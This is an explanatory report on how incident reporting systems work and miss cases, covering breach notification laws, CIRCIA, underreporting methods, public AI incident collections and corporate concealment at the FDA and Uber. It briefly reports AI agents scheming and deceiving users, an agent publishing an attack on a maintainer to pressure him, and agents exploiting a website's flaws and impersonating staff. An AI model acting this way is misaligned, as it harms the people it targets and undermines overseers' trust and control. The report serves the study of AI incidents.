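Adding up the reports collected under these different rules would not give the number of attacks, because one attack may appear in several collections or in none. Suppose ransomware stops a large American food company's factories for a week, but the attackers take no personal information. The state breach laws would not apply. Investors would learn of the attack if the company judged it material, and CISA would learn of it if CIRCIA were in effect. If the attackers instead copied some personnel files and left the factories running, the state laws would apply, but CISA might not receive a report.

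The laws also place the duty to report on the organisation that was attacked, whereas AI laws place it on the developer whose system caused the harm. In the Hugging Face break-in, a report from either company alone would have left out much of what happened.

### Did notification reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues used complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They had figures for 50 states over 16 half-year periods, from 2002 to 2009, which made 800 observations. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Their main model was roughly:

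log(identity theft reports) = state effect + period effect + b × (1 if the law is in force, otherwise 0) + controls

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country at once. The controls include income, unemployment, population and reports of other fraud. *b* measures the remaining change that coincided with the law. In a late draft, *b* was −0.057, or about 5.7% fewer reports, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. In the published version, the reduction is 6.1%.

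The result is less firm than the interval suggests. An early version of the study found no effect, according to a post by Romanosky that a breach-tracking blog reproduced (Dissent's *Recommended*, 2010). When the researchers used the rate per person instead of the logarithm, the draft's estimate fell to about 4% and was only marginally significant. Stricter laws had no greater effect than lenient ones.

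The size of the effect is also hard to explain through letters alone. The 5.7% is a share of all reported identity theft, whatever its cause. One survey that the researchers cite attributed 35% of identity fraud to information that businesses held. If the laws reduced only that part, they must have prevented about a sixth of it (5.7 ÷ 35). Yet fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint wrote to accepted free credit monitoring, and in another survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Perhaps companies improved their security to avoid having to send letters, but the study could not observe that directly.

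Kesari extended the data to 2020 and used a different method, synthetic control. He compared each state that adopted a law with a group of states without one, weighted so that their average identity theft rate had moved in the same way before the law. He attributed any later difference to the law. He estimated that states' first laws reduced identity theft reports by 5.55%, close to the earlier study's estimate.

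He also estimated the effects of particular provisions:

- Requiring companies to notify a state regulator: 9.58% fewer reports
- Requiring them to notify credit agencies: 7.71% fewer
- Setting a time limit for telling consumers: 9.32% fewer
- Requiring notice even when the company considers the risk of harm low: 4.91% more

The larger effect of telling a regulator is encouraging for AI reporting, but Kesari's method cannot show how it arose. Regulators may have investigated companies, or companies may have tightened security for fear of being investigated. The result also does not show that regulators learned anything from analysing the reports together. The increase in the last row may mean that people who receive too many letters stop reading them. It could also mean that more letters prompted more complaints without any more theft, although Kesari finds little evidence for that.

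Other studies of much the same period reach different conclusions. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws, and no longer-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. They suggest that inconsistent standards and poor publication of the notices may explain this. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) analysed identity theft up to 2015. Like Kesari, it found that notifying regulators helps, but it associated time limits with more identity theft, where he found less.

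Romanosky and colleagues did not use breach counts, because a disclosure law raises the count even if it prevents some breaches. Comparing states may also understate the benefit. The duty depends on where customers live, and Vaaler (2023) notes in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* that large companies have customers in virtually every state, including California. A national retailer that improved its security because of California's law would have protected people in Ohio before Ohio had its own law. Neither point refutes the finding on misuse, so a small benefit is plausible but far from settled.

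### What the notices made possible, and what they left out

Before the laws, outsiders had no regular way of learning about breaches. Afterwards, volunteers and companies gathered the notices into databases, which researchers have used to study, for example, how a few very large breaches account for much of the total loss. The laws also helped insurers, because they gave breached companies fairly predictable costs, such as sending letters, staffing a call centre and paying for credit monitoring. An insurer can cover these costs and partly estimate them from the number of records lost.

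Estimating the chance of a breach is harder because the notices, like the crash reports, lack exposure data and don't show what protections companies had. Romanosky and colleagues cite evidence that very few of the letters told consumers which data had been compromised. They could not trace a particular breach to the thefts that followed, since 56% of identity theft victims in one survey did not know how the thief had obtained their information. They supported a proposal to make banks release data on identity theft, which would have supplemented the breach notices.

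The state laws also set different thresholds for notice. At least 25 of the early laws required notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm was likely. A company could therefore have to notify customers in one state but not customers in another who had the same data stolen. Differences between states in the number of notices partly reflected the wording of their laws.

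The companies with the weakest security may also report the least. The Kansas City Fed's review warns that they may fail to detect breaches at all. Some companies also hide what they find, as Uber did after a breach in 2016.

### Did notification lead to security requirements?

Disclosure was supposed to make companies protect data better without the government telling them how, but companies could often bear the costs of a breach. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and Reed Elsevier later bought it. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million after a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%. A company might reasonably conclude that good security would cost more than occasionally having to disclose a breach.

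Some states added direct requirements. California passed a general duty to use "reasonable" security in 2004, before the ChoicePoint scandal and other states' notices. Massachusetts adopted its breach law in 2007, months after TJX, which is based there, disclosed its breach. The law also required a state agency to write binding security standards, which took effect in 2010. The timing suggests that this one famous breach prompted the standards, since the state had no mandatory notices to study when it adopted the law.

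California made the clearest use of accumulated reports. In 2016 the attorney general's office analysed 657 breaches that organisations had reported to it over four years. It recommended a published list of 20 security controls, such as keeping an inventory of devices and fixing known flaws, as the minimum for "reasonable" security. The reports thus helped to clarify a vague existing duty. The recommendation came 14 years after SB 1386 passed, but only four years after the state began collecting the notices centrally, and courts did not have to follow it.

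Europe mostly did not follow this sequence, and its legislators required security without waiting for breach reports to show that it was necessary. The GDPR requires organisations both to secure personal data and to report breaches, and the security duty is older, having already appeared in a 1995 directive. NIS2 likewise requires covered organisations to manage cyber risks as well as report incidents. Regulators can still use the reports to decide whom to investigate.

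### Three weeks for pipelines, years for everyone else

On 7 May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran out. Until then, the federal government had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security for pipelines as well as airports, issued a directive within three weeks. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. On 20 July a second directive required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of how operators had designed their systems.

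TSA imposed both reporting and security duties within 11 weeks of the attack, but the reports did not lead to the security duties. The reporting duty was less than two months old when TSA imposed the security measures, so the agency could have learned little from the reports. It already knew from the Colonial attack that one attack could interrupt a region's fuel supply.

TSA could act quickly because the law lets it issue emergency security directives without first asking for public comments, and because it was regulating a small group of operators. But the speed caused problems with the second directive, which operators said prescribed measures unsuited to industrial equipment. In 2022 TSA replaced it with a version that set goals and let operators choose more of the methods. TSA also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

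Prominent attacks also led to CIRCIA. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to Colonial and to SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign in which hackers reached government networks through widely used software. After both attacks, officials worried that voluntary reports gave them too little information about attacks on American networks. Congress acted more because of this lack of reports than because of what the reports contained.

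President Biden signed CIRCIA in March 2022. Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and a further 18 months to finish it. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) recounts what happened next:

- April 2024: CISA published its proposal.
- October 2025: it missed the legal deadline for the final rule.
- Early 2026: it scheduled public meetings, then postponed them when its parent department's funding lapsed.
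- May 2026: it missed its own new target.
- June 2026: more than 1,200 people took part in the rescheduled meetings.

CISA then missed a September target too. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. CISA appears not to have published the rule by early December 2026, more than four and a half years after the law passed. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

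The proposal's breadth explains part of the delay. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Businesses objected to the number of companies covered, the sensitive information they would have to hand over and the overlap with other reporting duties. They also warned that the definition of an incident would flood CISA with trivial reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Kesari's result on low-risk breaches gives that warning some support, although companies have an interest in reporting less. In September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber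 leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

The finished system could supply much of what the breach letters lacked. CISA would be able to subpoena information, and the proposal would require organisations to keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). CIRCIA also partly separates learning from punishment, as American aviation does. It generally bars agencies from using a report to take action against the company that filed it, but expressly allows reports to inform cybersecurity regulations.

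Since 9 November 2026, CISA has asked for attackers' techniques in a standard vocabulary on its existing incident report form, so that analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. But only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA under its existing general requirements, and filling in the form is still voluntary for most private companies.

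## How many incidents do reporting systems miss?

CISA can't tell from voluntary reports how many cyberattacks take place, and some would go unreported even if reporting were required by law. To measure underreporting, researchers need evidence from outside the reporting system. They have measured it mostly in medicine and workplace safety, where they have found that reporting systems miss anywhere from about a seventh of cases to nearly all of them.

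### Checking reports against other evidence

The most direct way to measure underreporting is to look for incidents in records kept for another purpose. If doctors reported six reactions to a drug and a search of their patients' medical records found 100, the reporting rate would be 6%. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a 2006 review of such comparisons by Hazell and Shakir found that as many as 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The same article also mentions underreporting rates above 95%, so 94% was evidently not the maximum.

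When the two sources cover different numbers of patients, researchers have to compare rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two eye medicines. It compared the number of reported reactions per daily dose sold with the number per dose taken in a study that had actively looked for reactions.

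Another method is to ask people which incidents they didn't report. *Obscured by administrative data?* surveyed hospital workers near Boston on whether they had been hurt at work in the past year badly enough to need medical advice or time off, and whether they had reported it. Surveys like this can find injuries that are missing from official records, but only those that respondents recognised at the time and still remember.

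Surveys about drug reactions have a serious weakness because they miss reactions that health workers don't recognize. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 38% of the 132 health workers who answered admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never reported one, 78% said they had never come across a suspected reaction. Some may have been right, but others had probably seen reactions and mistaken them for symptoms of the patient's illness, so those cases would be missing from both the survey and the reporting system.

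It would be convenient to find the typical reporting rate once and correct every count by it. If a tenth of incidents reach the authority, for example, multiply the reports by ten. But the rate varies too much, even among severe reactions that doctors should find hard to overlook:

| Reaction | Cases | Share reported | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis (a life-threatening skin reaction), Canada | 674 | 4% | 25 |
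| Anaphylaxis caused by drugs other than antibiotics | 80 | 47.5% | 2.1 |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% | 1.4 |

Anyone who applied the Australian factor to the Canadian reports would have estimated about 38 cases, when there were 674.

The reporting rate can also depend on who must report. Manufacturers must tell VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system, about every adverse event they learn of, while health professionals must report only certain ones, according to *Death and Disability Reported with Cases of Vaccine Anaphylaxis*. VAERS detects anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, about as well as other systems, according to *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines*. Doctors take both conditions seriously, so this result is weak evidence about milder reactions, which a patient may never mention to anyone.

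A correction factor from medicine is even less likely to work for AI. A factor for chatbots that give bad medical advice may not suit agents that delete files, because the owner of a deleted file is much more likely to notice than someone given bad advice. Developers also replace their models and change their monitoring within months, so a factor accurate in January could be wrong by summer. Drug researchers can check reports against hospital records, but the nearest equivalent for AI is usually a log that belongs to the company.

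### Estimating a total from two lists

Two incomplete records can give an estimate of the total number of incidents when no complete record exists. Suppose a public database lists 60 AI incidents from one year, a regulator has reports of 40, and 8 incidents are on both lists. Together the lists contain 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 distinct incidents.

The regulator heard about eight of the database's 60 incidents, or 13.3%. If it also heard about 13.3% of all incidents, its 40 reports are 13.3% of the total:

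estimated total = 60 × 40 / 8 = 300

By this estimate, 208 incidents are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch has marks.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With five shared incidents the total would be 480, and with 12 it would be 200. Someone has to decide whether two vague descriptions refer to the same event, and a few mistakes can change the estimate by hundreds.

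The method also assumes that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false, because a dramatic incident attracts both journalists and regulators. Suppose that there really were 300 incidents, 100 of them conspicuous and 200 obscure:

| | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Database finds 50% and 5% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
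| Regulator hears of 35% and 2.5% | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Expected on both lists | 17.5 | 0.25 | 17.75 |

The lists are as long as before, but the formula now gives 60 × 40 / 17.75, or about 135 incidents, which is less than half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately would solve the problem in theory, but in most years the lists would share no obscure incidents, so the formula would require dividing by zero for that group.

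The estimate could also be too high if, for example, the database covered mainly American incidents and the regulator mainly European ones, because few incidents would then appear on both lists.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applies the method to two sets of workplace injury records, one with 70,063 injuries and the other with 44,075. The sets shared 31,189 injuries, so together they contained 82,949. The simple formula gives about 16,100 injuries missing from both. The researchers adjusted for workers' sex, age and country of birth, partly to make the assumption of independence more plausible, and estimated that 13,522 were missing, or about 14% of all injuries. Underreporting was 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs than among those in standard ones, so even within one country a single correction factor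 would have hidden a difference between groups.

An official survey can miss more than the records it is supposed to supplement. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* describes a study that matched individual injuries in six American states. Workers' compensation systems missed more than 180,000 injuries that made people lose time at work, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey missed almost 340,000. About 69,000 were in neither source.

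### How missing reports hide a change

A regulator might not mind missing most incidents if it could still see whether they were becoming more common. If the share of incidents that get reported stays the same, reports will on average double when incidents double. But with few reports, chance variation can easily hide the change.

Suppose a serious kind of AI incident happens five times a year on average, and then the average rises to ten. The regulator knows the earlier average and uses one year's reports to decide whether the danger has grown. To limit false alarms, it uses a 5% significance test, concluding that incidents have increased only if a count that high or higher would occur in at most 5% of years without any increase.

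Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, an average of five incidents a year gives a 6.8% chance of nine or more and a 3.2% chance of ten or more. The regulator therefore needs at least ten reports. If the true average doubles to ten, the chance of ten or more incidents in a year is 54%, so even with complete reporting the regulator would detect the doubling only about half the time.

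| Share of incidents reported | Average reports before and after | Reports needed | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 and 10 | 10 | 54% |
| Half | 2.5 and 5 | 6 | 38% |
| A tenth | 0.5 and 1 | 3 | 8% |

If only a tenth of incidents were reported, the regulator would need ten years of reports after the increase to have the same 54% chance. Underreporting is much less of a problem when incidents are common. A rise from 500 to 1,000 a year would almost certainly show up even if only a tenth of them reached the regulator, but the most severe incidents are usually rare.

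The calculation also understates the regulator's difficulty, because in practice the regulator would have to estimate the earlier average, and the reporting rate might change.

### What the public AI collections count

Three public projects try to count AI incidents without relying on company reports. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover many kinds of harm. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks for AI systems that deceive users, ignore instructions or get around restrictions.

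| Collection | Latest count | How it finds cases | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1,828 (November 2026) | Public submissions and editors' research, often from news | Incidents that nobody publicises or submits |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | Software that scans and classifies news | Anything journalists don't cover |
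| Loss of Control Observatory | More than 1,600 incidents (August 2026) | AI models that screen posts on X | Incidents that users miss or don't post |

The OECD's total is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database's, largely because its software counts a much wider range of events. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an airline's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components as a hazard. The total had grown by more than 900 since around the end of September, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Some of the growth may therefore come from journalists writing more about AI.

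Both collections miss harms that don't make news. In November, the OECD's monitor included a case in which Anthropic's Claude had accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes. A student who lost an essay the same way would be much less likely to appear in it. Mengesha and colleagues add that collections based on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm.

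The number of entries in the AI Incident Database also depends on what its editors choose to investigate. They added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026 and 148 in the three months to July. In the *AI Incident Roundup* on the second batch, Atherton (2026) warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurs. He had noticed reports of fake AI videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

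The editors also add old incidents. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, allegedly based on facial recognition. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's counts for past years keep changing. This year's count will usually have had less time to accumulate entries than last year's.

One entry can also represent thousands of harms. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. They counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in the 12 entries, because a few described many users at once. One of those few relied on a statement by OpenAI. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of the about 4 million harmful conversations they estimated for that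 year.

### Looking for incidents on social media

The Loss of Control Observatory is meant to find incidents that news-based collections miss. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI along with deception or shock and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then read the posts and screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9 on how convincingly it showed "scheming" (secretly pursuing a goal the user didn't intend) or related behaviour. It gave 895 posts at least five points. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

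Most of these 698 were borderline. The model gave 516 of them a score of five, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility, and only 30 scored seven or more. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. The model's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. This suggests that the model applies the scale sensibly, but agreement with experts can't show that a screenshot is genuine.

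The monthly count rose from 65 incidents to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue from this comparison that growing online discussion does not explain the increase. The check is sensible, but it does not show whether the increase came from more dangerous systems, greater use, or both.

Later counts do not show a steady climb either. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye. Unless the method had changed, June's count must have been well below the 319 from the month to mid-March. The June and July figures alone would therefore suggest rapid growth, even though July's count was close to March's.

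The method misses incidents among people who don't use X and at companies that don want to publish screenshots of their own software misbehaving. It also misses successful deception, since users who don't realise that an agent lied have nothing to post. Because it excludes experiments, it could also leave out events like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

Even so, the Observatory finds many cases that news-based collections miss. It counted more than 300 incidents in July, whereas Atherton classed 11 of the AI Incident Database's 148 new entries from May to July as involving agents or cybersecurity. The two collections define incidents differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

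The two-list method cannot reliably estimate the true number of AI incidents from these collections, because they break its assumptions. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on news, so conspicuous incidents are likely to be in both and the estimate would be too low. The Observatory's cases come from a different source, but the collections do not always count the same thing. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in its monitor about a news story on the Observatory's 300 or so July incidents. Matching the two lists would mean deciding whether that entry counts as one shared incident, 300 or none.

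### What developers' logs contain

AI developers have much better evidence than outsiders. A developer's logs can show what an agent did even when no user complained, and they include runs in which nothing went wrong, which public collections lack. A developer could have people closely examine a random sample of 10,000 runs and estimate both the rate of incidents and the share that its automated monitors had missed, neither of which an outsider could estimate from a list of news stories.

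A recent case shows how much incident reports depend on access to the logs. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, tried to exploit security flaws in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch published an account, which the AI Incident Database recorded as incident 1,828. Epoch could describe what had reached its website and employees, but it did not name the models because it had not independently verified Trajectory's account of which ones were involved.

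Logs help only if somebody looks at them, as Anthropic's late discovery of its three break-ins showed. They also don't always show what happened outside the company's systems. A developer may see that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice without learning whether the user followed it, while a hospital might know about the injury but not the conversation. To measure harm properly, someone would have to combine both sets of records, as the American researchers did with injury records.

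### What a few cases can reveal

Missing reports matter less when the aim is to discover that a kind of failure exists. Doctors report only a fraction of drug reactions, but their reports can reveal rare ones that clinical trials missed, as *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out. After American regulators approved vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus, experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention read the serious reports in VAERS, a vaccine safety reporting system, and found several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Such reports generally can't establish that a vaccine caused an illness, according to *Early Safety Findings Among Persons Aged ≥60 Years*, but researchers can use them to decide what to investigate.

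Analysts have rules for deciding when a few reports deserve attention. In *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, González Mariño (2026) required at least three cases. The syndrome's share of reports about this vaccine also had to be at least double its share of reports about other vaccines, and the difference had to pass a statistical test.

The same rule could work for AI. Suppose an authority has 200 reports about one coding agent, and four of them (2%) describe it deleting backups. Of 10,000 reports about other agents, 50 (0.5%) describe the same thing. The share is four times as high for the first agent and the difference passes González Mariño's test, so four reports would be enough to justify an investigation. The authority would not need to know how much people used each agent, and underreporting would not distort the comparison if it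 affected all the agents and types of failure equally. Publicity could still mislead the authority, since a famous case of deleted backups might prompt other users of the same agent to report theirs.

One well-documented case is sometimes enough to show that AI agents can behave in a certain way, even without an incident rate. In the highest-scoring incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, an agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used piece of open-source software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything of the kind. The incident showed that an agent in ordinary use could try to pressure a person into giving way.

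## How do organisations influence what is counted?

Some incidents are missing from official records because nobody noticed them, and others because of an organisation's choices. A company can define reportable events narrowly, classify a particular event as below the reporting threshold, or send a report late or with little detail. It can also make staff less likely to discover events or tell their managers about them.

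A company can lower the incident count by lying to investigators about a theft, but it can also do so within the rules by using an exemption from the regulator, and honest lawyers can disagree about what "serious" means. Any of these can lower the count by the same amount, so readers can't tell from the count which of them happened.

### An exemption that kept millions of reports out of sight

American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when one of their medical devices malfunctions or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Doctors and researchers look for dangerous devices in MAUDE, a public database of these reports. Manufacturers prefer to have few entries there, partly because sales representatives can show a doctor the public reports and ignore the non-public ones, as a former device company manager explained in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports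 Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

From 1997 the FDA let manufacturers apply to leave certain well-known problems out of their individual reports and send the agency periodic summaries instead. The public could not see these summaries. Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, counted 108 of these exemptions in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* and explained that they let reviewers concentrate on new dangers. That was a reasonable aim, since about 15 people had been reading thousands of often nearly identical reports a month.

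For some devices, the exemptions kept almost all reports out of the public database, MAUDE. In 2016 the FDA received 84 public reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the hidden programme. MAUDE therefore held fewer than 1% of the total. Medtronic, the market leader, used the exemptions, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it did not. A surgeon comparing the two companies in MAUDE would probably have seen a much larger share of Ethicon's problems than of Medtronic's.

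The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE after a stapler locked during an operation and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. His survey showed a problem with the public record but not its cause. Years later, KFF Health News traced the problem to an FDA exemption programme, after searching public records for passing references to exemptions and questioning the agency for months. Even a former head of the FDA said he had never heard of the programme.

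The FDA formally ended the programme in June 2019 and released the data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in the release. The agency had begun reviewing stapler safety soon after the first article appeared, and by October 2021 it had reclassified staplers to increase its oversight of them. Stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 reports in the programme's first 28 months, almost two decades earlier, so the FDA already had the evidence. Publicity seems to have done more than the reports to make it act.

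*FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, says breast implant makers concealed injuries in these summaries. The summaries did give users of MAUDE a false impression, but the companies sent them to the FDA in a form it had approved.

The programme excluded deaths, apart from certain ones involving older heart valves, but some companies filed them. KFF Health News found 59 ineligible deaths in the data and signs that companies had later corrected only eight of them. The FDA replied that some were errors and that it had sometimes required a public report as well. Medtronic disputed the cause of one death, which involved an insulin pump. It said the patient had died of a stroke and pneumonia, so the death did not belong in MAUDE, and it may well be right.

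Manufacturers can still ask for exemptions, according to RAPS's *FDA to end alternative summary reporting*. A newer programme also lets them summarise malfunctions, though not deaths or serious injuries, for more than 5,600 types of device. These summaries are public, but one entry can stand for many events, so counting entries underestimates the number of events.

### A theft that Uber called research

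In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code that Uber had left on a public website and used it to download drivers' personal information. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating the company's data security, and the investigation was still open in October 2016 when hackers found more keys in Uber's private code and took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

The second theft was very similar to the one the FTC was already investigating, so Uber had a strong incentive to call it something else. *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of staff tracked down the hackers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research under its "bug bounty" programme. Such programmes are legitimate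 and common, and reward outside researchers who find security flaws and report them to the company.

Paying a bounty was not in itself deceptive. If Uber had told the FTC everything and argued that the event was research, they would have disagreed about how to classify it. But nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the company encrypted such data, although the thieves had found some of it unencrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach more than a year after it happened.

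A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). The fine was half of what Uber had paid the hackers. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and rejected the argument that Uber could authorise the break-in after it happened. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court for review in March 2026, according to the docket for *Sullivan v. United States* (2026). Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement with the Department of Justice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons*.

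Prosecutors could bring the obstruction charge only because the FTC already had an open investigation. They could not have brought it against a company that relabelled a theft when no agency was investigating.

### Late and incomplete device reports

A manufacturer that delays a report can keep selling a device for longer without scrutiny, and it risks little if the regulator seldom enforces the deadline. Manufacturers must send most device reports to the FDA within 30 days of learning of the event. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (*The BMJ*, 2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues checked whether companies had met this deadline. For each initial report that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022, they counted the days between the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event and the date the FDA received the report.

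| Time from manufacturer's notification to FDA receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, announced in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* that manufacturers had missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports, but more than half of those had no usable date and some may have been on time. The study shows that about 600,000 reports were late, or 16% of those with valid dates. Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months, and 1,004 of them concerned deaths. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

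The missing dates are a problem because, without them, no one can check whether a company reported on time. Other omissions can be worse, such as the dragging that Cruise left out of its first crash reports. According to MedTech Dive's account of the BMJ article, device reports also lack many details and often categorise a patient's death as an injury or a malfunction.

Everhart and colleagues could not determine why the reports were late. The manufacturers supplied the notification dates, so a company that gave a later date than the true one would appear to have reported on time. But three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that most companies could meet the deadline.

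One of the most serious delays in reporting involved Philips, which recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports of problems before it notified the FDA.

### Injuries that never reach the record

An organisation's incident count can be too low even if it hides nothing, because its staff may not report every incident. Suppose a construction company pays each of 20 workers a $200 bonus for every month without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a cut hand loses $200 and costs the other 19 workers $3,800 between them. The manager may have introduced the bonus to encourage care, but workers can earn it just as easily by not reporting injuries, and each has a financial reason to want the others not to report theirs.

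The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined the accuracy of employers' injury records in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009). The Department of Labor said the report had identified worker intimidation and other disincentives to reporting. Whether employers must record an injury also depends partly on the treatment it receives, so withholding treatment can keep an injury off the record, though it could harm the worker. About a third of the health providers that GAO surveyed said they had been pressured to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid filing a report, according to ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks*.

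GAO learned this by surveying people who treated injured workers but did not keep the employer's records. The survey does not show how many injuries went unrecorded. Members of Congress had requested the report because they doubted official figures showing that injury rates fell from 1992 to 2007, but GAO did not conclude that those figures were wrong.

### Why an honest organisation can look worse

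After Medtronic lost its exemption, its public reports of problems with surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Someone who didn't know about the exemption might have concluded that the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

A company can produce a similar rise when it starts searching its own records. BD, one of the manufacturers with the most late reports in the BMJ study, told MedTech Dive that those reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. BD has an interest in that explanation, but if it is accurate, the company would have looked better in the study if it had not reviewed the records.

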